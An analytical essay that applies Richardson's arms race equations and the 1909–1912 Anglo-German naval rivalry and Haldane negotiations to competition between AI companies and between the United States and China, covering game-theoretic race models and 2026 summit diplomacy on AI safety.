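The spiral model treats each country's arming as a response to the other's. Lewis Fry Richardson began to write the same idea as a pair of equations more than fifty years before Jervis's book. Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his work on weather and turbulence, began studying the causes of war while serving with the Friends Ambulance Unit in the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) says the equations captured a common view of what had caused that war. Richardson cited Grey, the foreign secretary in 1909, who later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war".

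### The two equations

Call the arms of two rival countries x and y. The equations give the speed at which each side's arms grow:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival. If k is 0.9, each unit of arms the rival holds adds 0.9 units a year to the first country's rate of arming. The term ax is the burden of the arms the first country already has, which Richardson called fatigue and expense. The last term, g, is a standing grievance, positive if the country is dissatisfied and negative if it is content. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

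At the balance point neither side's arms change, so both rates are zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a and the second gives y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting one into the other and solving gives:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

Whether the two countries would stay near this point depends on how strongly they react to each other. Suppose the second country adds one ship. The first then wants k/a more ships, and the second, in response, wants another (k/a) × (l/b). If that product is less than one, that is, if ab is greater than kl, each round of building is smaller than the last and the race dies down. If it is more than one, each round is bigger.

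*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the condition. Any departure from the balance point changes at two rates, the solutions of λ² + (a + b)λ + ab − kl = 0. Both are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both rates must be negative and the departure fades, but if ab is smaller, one rate is positive and the departure grows.

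A small change in the reaction terms can therefore turn a stable balance into unlimited growth. Suppose a = b = g = h = 1 and both countries start with no arms. If k = l = 0.9, the balance point is 1.9/0.19, or 10, and both sides settle there. If k = l = 1.1, the balance point is −10, which neither country can reach from zero, and arms grow without limit.

| Years | Each side's arms if k = l = 0.9 | Each side's arms if k = l = 1.1 |
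|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 536 |

Countries that are content can also race. With k = l = 1.1 and g = h = −1, the balance point is +10 but unstable. Both countries disarm if they start with 9 units each, but race if they start with 11. Richardson thought cases like this should make people slower to accuse a rival of aggression. He suspected that much of what people blamed on hostile aims (g and h) was really defensiveness (k and l).

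### Richardson's test on military budgets

Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. He used their defence budgets in millions of pounds, which the lecture notes reprint from his posthumous book *Arms and Insecurity* (1960).

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | All four |
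|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

The alliances were of similar size, so he assumed that they reacted equally strongly (k = l) and felt the burden equally (a = b). Adding the two equations then gives a simple rule for the total:

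d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

If the rule is right, a graph of yearly growth against total spending should be a straight line with slope k − a. Four pairs of neighbouring years give four points.

| Period | Average total (£m) | Increase (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 |

The points lie almost exactly on a straight line. An ordinary least-squares fit has a slope of 0.73 a year and reaches zero growth at £194.9 million, close to Richardson's figure of £194 million. Spending above that level was about £4 million in 1909, then £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million, roughly doubling each year.

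In Richardson's original equations, countries with no grievances should balance at zero arms, so he needed to explain why the balance point was £194 million. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938), he redefined x as threats minus cooperation, which included trade, travel and correspondence. He concluded that goodwill between the alliances would have just offset £194 million of military spending. They spent £199 million in 1909, and the race began. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes his remark that foreign politics was then somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

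The fit does not depend on the last year. A line drawn through only the first three points predicts that spending would rise by about £52 million between 1912 and 1913, close to the actual rise of £50 million.

### Why a straight line proves so little

The slope gives only the difference between k and a. A value of 0.73 could mean a strong reaction to the rival, with k = 1.73 and a = 1. It could equally mean k = 0 and a = −0.73, in which case neither alliance reacts to the other and each one's spending grows faster the more it already spends. Smith makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that steady exponential growth could come from arms industries and their allies inside each country, or from two countries responding to a third.

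Subtracting one of Richardson's equations from the other, instead of adding them, predicts that the wider the spending gap between the alliances, the more slowly it should grow. In his own table, France and Russia outspent the other side by £31.4 million in 1909, by £34.0 million, £40.7 million and £51.3 million in the next three years, and by £44.4 million in 1913. The gap grew faster each year until 1912 and then shrank. The two alliances therefore did not behave as Richardson expected, although their total spending did. A straight line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the growth of the total, but for only about 6% of the variation in the growth of the gap.

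This may be partly due to his simplifying assumption that the alliances were alike. But without it, each alliance has three unknowns to estimate from only four observations, so almost any equation will seem to fit. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, warns that with six observations and four explanatory variables, even a fit that accounts for 99% of the variation is barely significant. He also states that the pre-war data disconfirm Richardson's two-nation model, citing a proof in his 1975 book.

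The rule for the total could not have held for long either. If the amount spent above £194 million had kept doubling, the four countries would have been spending around £3.2 billion a year by 1918, about one and a half times the German national product that Skold's figures imply. War, bankruptcy or a change in governments' behaviour would have had to stop the growth, and the equations include none of these.

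A more basic problem for the dreadnought race is that the data omit Britain. The budgets also combine army and navy spending, so the naval race can't be seen in them. German spending fell slightly from 1909 to 1911, while Germany was starting four capital ships a year, and more than half of the final jump in the total came from Germany's army expansion of 1913.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find stable equations of Richardson's kind in military budgets. *Arms Race Modeling*, an econometric article, examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. It tested whether one side's past spending helped to explain the other's, and found that spending was independent in most pairs. There was evidence of a stable reaction between India's and Pakistan's budgets from 1962 to 1997, but Smith reports that the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time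 both countries became nuclear powers.

### Did Britain and Germany react to each other?

Separate models exist for the dreadnought race. The first was Lambelet's *The Anglo-German Dreadnought Race, 1905-1914* (1974), followed by his *A Numerical Model of the Anglo-German Dreadnought Race* (1975). A later article, *Dynamics of Arms Races* (Lambelet, Luterbacher and Allan, 1979), describes the central question as "mutual stimulation vs. self-stimulation". The two are hard to separate with numerical models. Rattinger found that Lambelet's earlier model of the Middle Eastern arms race fitted the data impressively, but that many of its coefficients were not significant because the explanatory variables rose and fell together. The dreadnought race poses the same difficulty because the two fleets grew side by side for nine years.

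Stoll (*Steaming in the Dark?*, 1992) got better results by counting weapons instead of money and by using a much longer period. He modelled the size of the British navy from 1860 to 1913, assuming that decision makers follow simple rules and watch their rivals' existing fleets, and the models were highly accurate. Bolks and Stoll (*The Arms Acquisition Process*, 2000) extended the approach to the capital ships of all the major powers from 1860 to 1986, added domestic politics and the general level of threat, and judged that it had "a good deal of validity".

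These results make sense for Britain, which for years had an explicit rule that its fleet should match the next two largest navies combined. But accuracy is a weak test, because battleships last for decades and last year's fleet always predicts this year's well. Most of Stoll's period also comes before the German challenge, so a good fit shows that Britain responded to its rivals in general but provides much less evidence about Germany's behaviour.

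The orders suggest that Britain reacted to Germany more than Germany reacted to Britain. Britain quadrupled its orders between 1908 and 1909, while Germany kept to the four ships a year set by its 1908 law. 1914-1918-online describes the German build-up as methodical and carefully managed by the Imperial Naval Office. Germany did change its plans, but by passing new laws every few years.

In Richardson's terms, k was large for Britain and l was close to zero for Germany in any one year, so the product kl is close to zero and the race is stable. Germany builds to its plan, Britain builds to some multiple of it, and both level off. This fits what happened at sea after 1909 better than the runaway growth Richardson found on land.

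The race could have gone differently if each side had insisted on its preferred ratio. Crowe wanted two British ships for every German one, which makes k/a equal to 2. Tirpitz wanted two German ships for every three British, which makes l/b equal to two thirds. The product is four thirds, which is more than 1, so no pair of fleets could satisfy both men. If Germany had 10 ships, Britain would want 20, Germany would then want about 13, and Britain would then want about 27. Germany stopped following this sequence because the Reichstag would not pay for it and the army wanted the money.

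Rattinger proposes two changes to the equations that would suit navies. The first spreads each reaction over several years, since a ship ordered in response to a rival takes years to pay for and finish. The second lets countries respond to increases but ignore reductions. If governments behave that way, a state that slows its building to calm its rival will get nothing in return, whereas Richardson's original equations would predict that the rival responds.

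### What x and y would be in AI

Capital spending is the easiest quantity to put into the equations for AI because companies publish it, but it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Compute is closer to what matters, though outsiders have to estimate it. The rivals presumably care about capability, but nobody has a good unit for it, since scoring 80% on a test rather than 40% does not mean a system is twice as capable.

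Even perfect spending figures would not solve Richardson's problem of telling a reaction from a shared cause. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all plan enormous investments in 2026. They may be reacting to each other, or they may all have seen the same rise in customer demand. The timing of announcements would be more informative. If one company regularly raised its planned spending soon after a rival did, without a rise in its own sales to justify it, that would be evidence that k, the strength of the reaction to a rival, is above zero.

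The equations also omit limits on supply, which matter in the competition between the United States and China. Chinese developers may react very strongly to American progress, but the shortage of memory and advanced chips limits how much compute they can add, so a high l would have little effect.

The largest difference from 1909 is in the cost term, a. Every dreadnought added to the burden on taxpayers because it earned nothing, whereas a data centre can earn revenue that offsets some of its cost, which lowers a. When the two sides are alike, the balance point is g/(a − k). With g = 1 and k = 0.9, it is 10 if a is 1. If revenue lowers a to 0.95, the balance point doubles to 20. If a falls to 0.9, there is no balance point and spending keeps growing. A modest increase in revenue could therefore keep a race from levelling off, even if neither side became more hostile or more afraid.

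If AI earned more than it cost, *a* would be negative and spending would grow even without a rival. The word "race" may then be misleading, since bakeries and railways also expand when they are profitable. But if investors decided that the revenue would not come, they would raise *a* for every company at once, much as the Reichstag did for Tirpitz.

All this assumes that *a* measures cost. Smith notes that *a* could also represent bureaucratic inertia, or how quickly a country adjusts to the level of arms it wants, and revenue need not affect either.

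The outcome also depends on whether companies react to a rival's level or to its lead. Richardson considered a version in which each side responds to the difference, y − x. As long as arms are a net burden, this version always settles down, because a country that has caught up stops reacting. He rejected it as inadequate because arms races do occur. It may be worth reconsidering for AI, since a company that only wants to avoid falling behind could stop once it caught up, though a company that wants to be ahead could not.

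Smith mentions an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the one before. An arms race in such technologies can have several balance points, and an agreement might move both sides from one with high levels of arms to one with low levels. AI that helps build better AI would have increasing returns.

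### Racing to the precipice

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Economists and philosophers have since built models in which the rivals do think, each choosing its best response to the others. The best-known model of this kind for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

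In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

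When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little, but when μ is low, a reckless team can beat a more skilled one.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the expected gain is se × ε/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so the team chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams, n, or the enmity between them, e, increases.

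Now suppose each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's. Strong teams take more care because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks. Each team's safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which limits the danger.

If all teams have full information, only the distance Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ. This is not worth doing if s − Δ is less than s(1 − e), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken, so it takes more risk when its rival is close.

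The formulas for the overall chance of disaster give these results for a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Surprisingly, learning about the rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first row. In the second row, with less enmity and a lower μ, it lowers the risk. So the model does not show that sharing information is always harmful, although people sometimes cite it that way.

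The safest case assumes complete ignorance, which is hard to imagine in 2026, when companies constantly test their own models. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption in 2013 by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That leaves the last two columns, and the choice between them depends on enmity, which nobody can measure.

The model also has only one round. Each team chooses its safety level once, the first AI determines the outcome, and no team can punish another for skimping on safety. This makes it a poor guide to proposals like Grey's exchange of naval information, which could help only by letting each side respond to what it learned.

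### Formal models from 2025 and 2026

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rival firms that watch and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and development costs nothing.

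Suppose racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms keep to the safety threshold, their profits therefore grow by 5% a year. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by keeping to the threshold if the risk is above 5% a year, and both prefer to race if it is below 5%.

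A firm deciding alone has a stronger incentive to race, because it can take some of its rival's profits if the rival holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). When the risk is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

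Their result on secrecy is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to maintain. The two results are compatible because they apply to different settings. When a team has only one move, knowing its rival's position can tempt it to gamble. Over a long contest, the same information lets each side hold back, because it would soon notice if the other did not. AI companies release new models every few months, so their situation seems closer to the long contest, at least until one of them gains an irreversible lead.

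*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that rivals will race however terrible the catastrophe might be. Suppose that AI brings a catastrophe of size D with probability q, and that the catastrophe harms everyone equally whoever deploys first. Going first is then worth W − qD and going second is worth L − qD, where W and L are the values of each outcome before counting the catastrophe. Because qD is the same in both, the decision to race depends only on whether W is larger than L.

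This result depends on q being the same whether or not one side holds back. If one side's restraint lowers the probability even slightly, to r, the difference between the two choices includes (q − r)D, and a large enough D will outweigh any prize. This applies to the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe. Risk depends on the most capable model in existence, so if one firm stops, the other becomes the leader and has its own reasons to avoid disaster. The bleak result fits a rival that will deploy on the same date regardless, but is much less convincing for one that also fears disaster.

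*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how severe a catastrophe must be before pausing is in their own interest. It also reports a dispute over whether the states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state prefers to race even if it is sure the other will pause. In a trust dilemma, it would pause if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it is unsure. Inspection and openness could solve a trust dilemma but would do little about a prisoner's dilemma, where what each side gains from winning has to change.

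The number of competitors also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams raises the risk in most cases. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. The naval race offers little evidence on this point because it had only two competitors, Britain and Germany.

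None of the models in these papers has been tested in the way Richardson attempted. Smith observes that game theorists tend to illustrate their mathematics with historical examples instead of testing it, and there is no completed AI race to test the AI models against. The models are most useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on, such as whether restraint by one side lowers the risk.

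Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. The country that is behind can still resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the prize for leading is large, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too big. A country that has almost caught up would presumably rather try to win, and one that is hopelessly behind has nothing to threaten the leader with.

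## Why limits on building were tied to political promises

In the bargain that Stafford and Trager model, the leader gives the weaker side technology. Germany instead wanted a political promise from Britain. Between 1909 and 1912, the German government offered to slow its shipbuilding if Britain would agree to stay out of a European war. Making an arms agreement depend on agreement about a separate political matter is called linkage.

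Britain wanted fewer German ships, and in return Germany wanted an assurance that Britain would not fight alongside France. Germany could start building again after a year or two, but Britain could not undo the effects of its neutrality once France had lost a war.

### What ships alone could buy

Britain first tried to limit ships without any political bargain. H. H. Asquith, who became prime minister in 1908, describes the attempt in his memoir *The Genesis of the War* (1923). In July 1906 the government announced that it would cut battleship construction by 25%, destroyers by 60% and submarines by a third. In March 1907 it offered to go further if other countries did the same, and asked the peace conference at The Hague to discuss the idea. The German chancellor replied that his government could not join a discussion it thought impractical. Emperor Wilhelm II told Sir Charles Hardinge of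 the British Foreign Office that the whole thing was the "greatest nonsense". When Hardinge pressed him in August 1908 to slow German shipbuilding, Wilhelm refused.

Asquith presents the German law of 1908 as a reply to British restraint. He was defending his own party's record, and the law had other causes, including Britain's introduction of the dreadnought. But Germany had a good reason to refuse matching cuts. If both countries had cut their programmes by a quarter, Britain would have kept its superiority and paid less for it. Bönker says in 1914-1918-online that this was why the British wanted an agreement.

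So Britain had to offer Germany something other than ships. Whether that made a deal easier depended on what Germany asked for. Suppose, using invented values, that if Germany slows its shipbuilding, Britain gains 3 and Germany loses 2. If Britain helps Germany gain colonies, Britain loses 1 and Germany gains 3. If Britain promises neutrality, Britain loses 8 and Germany gains 6.

| Deal | Net value to Britain | Net value to Germany |
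|---|---|---|
| Slowdown alone | +3 | −2 |
| Slowdown in return for colonies | +2 | +1 |
| Slowdown in return for neutrality | −5 | +4 |

Linking naval limits to political promises makes a deal possible if Germany will accept colonies, but not if it insists on British neutrality. This kind of linkage worked in the Washington treaties of 1922, which combined limits on battleships with political agreements about the Pacific.

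### Bethmann Hollweg's first offers

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg became German chancellor in 1909 and wanted to end the quarrel with Britain. Skold describes two years of offers in which Bethmann Hollweg proposed that both countries slow their shipbuilding, by an amount he did not specify, and sign a neutrality agreement that would weaken Britain's ties to France.

Tirpitz opposed him because a slowdown would prolong the "danger zone", the years when the German fleet was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. He wanted solid British concessions before he would consider slowing down. Grey objected that Britain would get nothing substantial in return for its neutrality.

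The law that fixed Germany's programme was another obstacle. In July 1910 Asquith told the Commons that Germany said it could change its programme only if the Reichstag, the German parliament, repealed the law, and that German public opinion would not support this. This constraint helped Germany in the negotiations, since its ministers could sincerely say they were unable to change the programme themselves. It also meant Britain could not be sure Bethmann Hollweg could deliver a slowdown if he promised one.

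August Bebel, the leader of Germany's Social Democrats, repeatedly urged the British Foreign Office not to compromise and to keep building warships. According to Skold, the Social Democrats feared that signs of British weakness would encourage Wilhelm to go to war.

### Haldane's visit to Berlin

In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco, where France was extending its control, and Britain backed France. The crisis passed, but it left the British and German governments worried. The shipping magnate Albert Ballin in Hamburg and the banker Sir Ernest Cassel in London helped arrange new talks between them.

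At the end of January 1912, Cassel took a memorandum to Berlin in which Britain asked Germany to recognise British naval superiority and to reduce its naval programme if possible, or at least not increase it. In return, Britain would discuss German colonial ambitions and exchange promises not to join in aggression. Britain therefore also tied naval limits to political terms, but it offered talks on colonies and a much weaker promise than neutrality.

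Haldane, the war secretary, arrived on 8 February to explore an agreement but had no authority to sign one. He warned Bethmann Hollweg that Britain would start two ships for each one that Germany added to its programme. The next day Wilhelm gave him a copy of the new navy bill, which Haldane put in his pocket without reading it.

Haldane, Wilhelm and Tirpitz could not agree on fleet ratios, so they planned to leave ships out of the treaty. Once the two countries had signed it, Wilhelm would announce that better relations allowed him to delay the new law and spread the building over a longer period. Germany could then have slowed down without publicly accepting an inferior fleet. The invented values leave out this advantage of linkage.

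The talks with Haldane also left a lot unwritten. Tirpitz offered to start the first extra ship in 1913 instead of 1912, and he and Wilhelm seem to have thought this was enough. Wilhelm later demanded that Britain return to Haldane's "offer", although Haldane had not been in a position to make one.

### Two promises about war

Bethmann Hollweg's first draft said that if either country became involved in a war, the other would observe at least "benevolent neutrality" and try to keep the war from spreading. Haldane replied that this would prevent Britain from helping France even if Germany attacked it and tried to seize the Channel ports.

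The draft's exception for existing agreements favoured Germany, which had formal alliances. Britain's understanding with France did not oblige it to fight. In 1915 the British Foreign Office complained that, under the draft, Germany could have supported its friends while Britain could not have defended its own. *Diplomacy of 1912*, a 1915 report in a New Zealand newspaper, includes both this complaint and the German account of the talks.

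On 14 March 1912 Grey offered a different formula, which the cabinet had approved. Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany, would not pursue an aggressive policy towards it, and would join no combination that aimed to attack it. Germany answered that civilised states already owed each other this much. In its last proposal, it asked Britain to remain neutral if war were "forced upon Germany".

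| How a war between Germany and France begins | British formula | Final German formula |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks without provocation | Britain may not join the attack | Britain must stay neutral |
| Germany attacks without provocation | Britain may defend France | Britain may defend France, but Germany can claim that France forced the war on it |
| The war spreads from a quarrel between their allies | Britain decides for itself | Germany can claim that the war was forced on it and demand neutrality |

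The two formulas differ most when it is unclear who started the war, as it was in 1914. Germany said its enemies had forced the war on it. The Foreign Office pointed out in *Diplomacy of 1912* that even Italy, Germany's ally, disagreed. Under the German formula, Britain would have had to argue about who was to blame while the German army advanced into France.

Both governments published their accounts during the war, when each had an interest in making the other look unreasonable. A British wartime speech reproduced by The Lonsdale Battalion, a local history site, says Germany wanted absolute neutrality and "a free hand" to dominate Europe. But *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane mission, says Bethmann Hollweg dropped his demand for absolute neutrality and accepted a promise that depended on who was the aggressor. The successive formulas support the thesis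 on this point. This was a real concession, but a smaller one than it appeared if Germany could always claim to be the victim.

Skold thinks the agreement Germany sought was not so different from the one Britain had with France, since neither would have formally guaranteed anything. I think this underrates how much the German text would have bound Britain. Britain's understanding with France left it free to decide whether to fight if war came, and Grey valued that freedom. A written promise of neutrality would have taken much of it away, and France and Russia would have known this as soon as Britain signed.

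### Why the new navy law mattered

The naval argument in Berlin was mainly about three extra battleships. When the Admiralty read the copy of the bill that Haldane had brought home, it found that the bill also provided for about 15,000 more men and a third active squadron of eight battleships. Asquith quotes Winston Churchill, who now headed the Admiralty, on the bill's effect on the active fleet.

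| Ships in the German active fleet | Under the old law | Under the 1912 law |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 17 | 25 |
| Battlecruisers and large armoured cruisers | 4 | 8 |
| Small cruisers | 12 | 18 |

Almost four fifths of the German navy would now be ready for war all year round. Previously, the German fleet had been weaker every winter because its ships were full of new recruits, and the Admiralty had used those months to repair its own ships and send crews to rest off the coast of Spain. Tirpitz offered to delay the three extra battleships, but this would not have made the German fleet weaker in winter again, so it would have done little to address the British navy's main worry.

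The British alarm may have been somewhat excessive. By Asquith's figures, Britain would still have had 49 battleships ready for service to Germany's 25 once the law took full effect. He expected the new law to add at least £3 million to Britain's naval estimates for the coming year, about 6% of its 1914 naval budget. This was a lot of money, but not nearly enough to justify risking the defeat of France.

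Germany introduced the bill in late March without substantial change. It had offered to give up ships it had not yet begun, and to the British this looked like a threat to build more unless Britain gave something in return. Germans could reply that Britain was asking them to give up a lawful programme for a promise that required Britain to give up nothing.

### Which concession could be taken back?

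Britain thought its concession was the permanent one, because its relationship with France might never recover. But Tirpitz had reason to think the same of his. A ship that Germany did not start in 1912 could not join the fleet in 1915, and a Reichstag that had been told the ships were unnecessary might refuse to vote for them later, whereas Britain could quickly get out of its promise by deciding that a particular war had not been forced on Germany.

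A bargain like this is easier to make when each side can give a little and wait to see what the other does. Shipbuilding can be limited in stages this way, but Britain would have had only one chance to keep or break a promise to stay neutral in a war.

The participants disagreed about what had gone wrong. Asquith blamed the neutrality formula and the navy law about equally. Bethmann Hollweg called the navy "important but not a deciding factor", and thought the real problem was that Britain would not let France and Russia doubt its support. He also admitted that introducing the navy law had been a mistake. 1914-1918-online says the talks had no chance of success because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage.

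I think Bönker is right about a bargain that traded ships for neutrality, but tying the two together was not the only reason Britain and Germany failed to agree on ships. Germany had turned down limits in 1907 and 1908, when it was not asking Britain for neutrality. Colonies were easier to settle, and by August 1913 the two governments had agreed on how to divide Portugal's African colonies into spheres of interest, with no limit on ships attached. Britain had then used up the concession it could most easily make without getting a slower German programme in return.

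### American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and said the channel would handle AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help the two governments find out whether a cyberattack, for example, was deliberate, but it does not limit what either country can build.

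The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced vaguer results. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (both quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls the guardrails "minimum" rather than "joint" and does not list them either.

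US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement issued after the talks. Without a text, nobody can say whether the agreement covers a system that selects targets for an officer to approve in a few seconds. In 1912 Grey and the German ambassador spent weeks arguing over one clause because both knew its wording would matter in a war. The "offer" that Wilhelm thought he heard from Haldane shows how easily an unwritten understanding can lead to accusations of bad faith.

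### What each side might want in return

The same meetings dealt with trade, chips and Taiwan. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by two months. This left tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare earths and technology restrictions for the next round, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short.

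The Shenzhen talks covered about $60 billion of tariff reductions, and the two sides agreed to keep the truce that expires in January. But BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. Taiwan also remained unsettled, and *'Let's race, not wrestle'* (2026) calls it a central security flashpoint in its account of the September summit.

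This is good evidence that the two governments bargain over chips and trade together, but much weaker evidence that either has tied AI safety to anything else. By the British account, the German ambassador was instructed in 1912 that Bethmann Hollweg would recommend giving up the essence of the navy bill only in return for neutrality. No comparable document or statement about AI guardrails is public, so any link between guardrails and other issues is an inference from a shared agenda.

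The inference is reasonable, because China has linked arms talks to Taiwan before. In July 2024 its foreign ministry said it had suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to the island. A quarrel over Taiwan could also interrupt the AI dialogue, even if nobody had made Taiwan a condition of it.

Comparing these subjects with the ones discussed in 1912 helps to show which might make a deal easier, though nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Tariffs and farm purchases resemble the colonies. They are fairly easy to concede, and if one side breaks its word, the other can restore a tariff within weeks. Taiwan is more like neutrality, because an American promise to stand aside would be very hard to take back once China controlled the island.

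Chips have no counterpart in the 1912 talks, since Germany never asked Britain to supply gun mountings in return for slowing its naval programme. If China agreed to let the United States keep its lead, it would most naturally ask for better access to chips, but those chips would help it close the gap that the agreement was meant to preserve. Chips could still be part of a deal if they came with limits on how China used them, or if the two sides were limiting something other than capability.

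### Does the weaker side have a reason to negotiate?

Niall Ferguson argues that China should want arms control now because it is behind the United States and therefore vulnerable to American action. He contrasts this with the Soviet Union, which did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons. The Soviet example is also the best argument against him, because a country that is behind may refuse any agreement that would keep it behind, as Tirpitz did, and wait until it can negotiate as an equal.

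A mutual limit on compute can favor either the leader or the follower, depending on whether it freezes both countries at their current levels or sets a common ceiling. Suppose the United States has 11 units of compute to China's one, the ratio Anthropic expects under tighter export controls. If both countries stop adding compute, China remains at one eleventh of the American level. If they instead agree on a ceiling of 15 units each, the United States can add only four units while China can add 14, so China can eventually catch up.

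China's weaker position therefore gives it a reason to talk, but not necessarily to accept a deal that would keep it behind. It could want limits on how the United States uses AI, or an emergency communication channel, without agreeing to limit its own progress. The September summit fits this reading, as the Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

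This is almost the reverse of the naval talks, in which the stronger side asked for limits and the weaker side refused. Britain wanted to stop an expensive competition it was already winning. American leaders seem to think they have more to gain by continuing. In May, Trump delayed an order that would have created voluntary government reviews of new models. Ferguson quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead.

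If the United States did change its mind, it would face Britain's problem of finding a concession that the other side wanted and that it could safely make. Tariff cuts might persuade China to accept an inspection scheme or a ban on certain military uses, but they are unlikely to persuade it to stay permanently behind. Concessions over Taiwan would be worth far more to Beijing, but Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, so the United States could lose the lead that the bargain was meant to secure.

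## Churchill's naval holiday and proposals for a mutual AI pause

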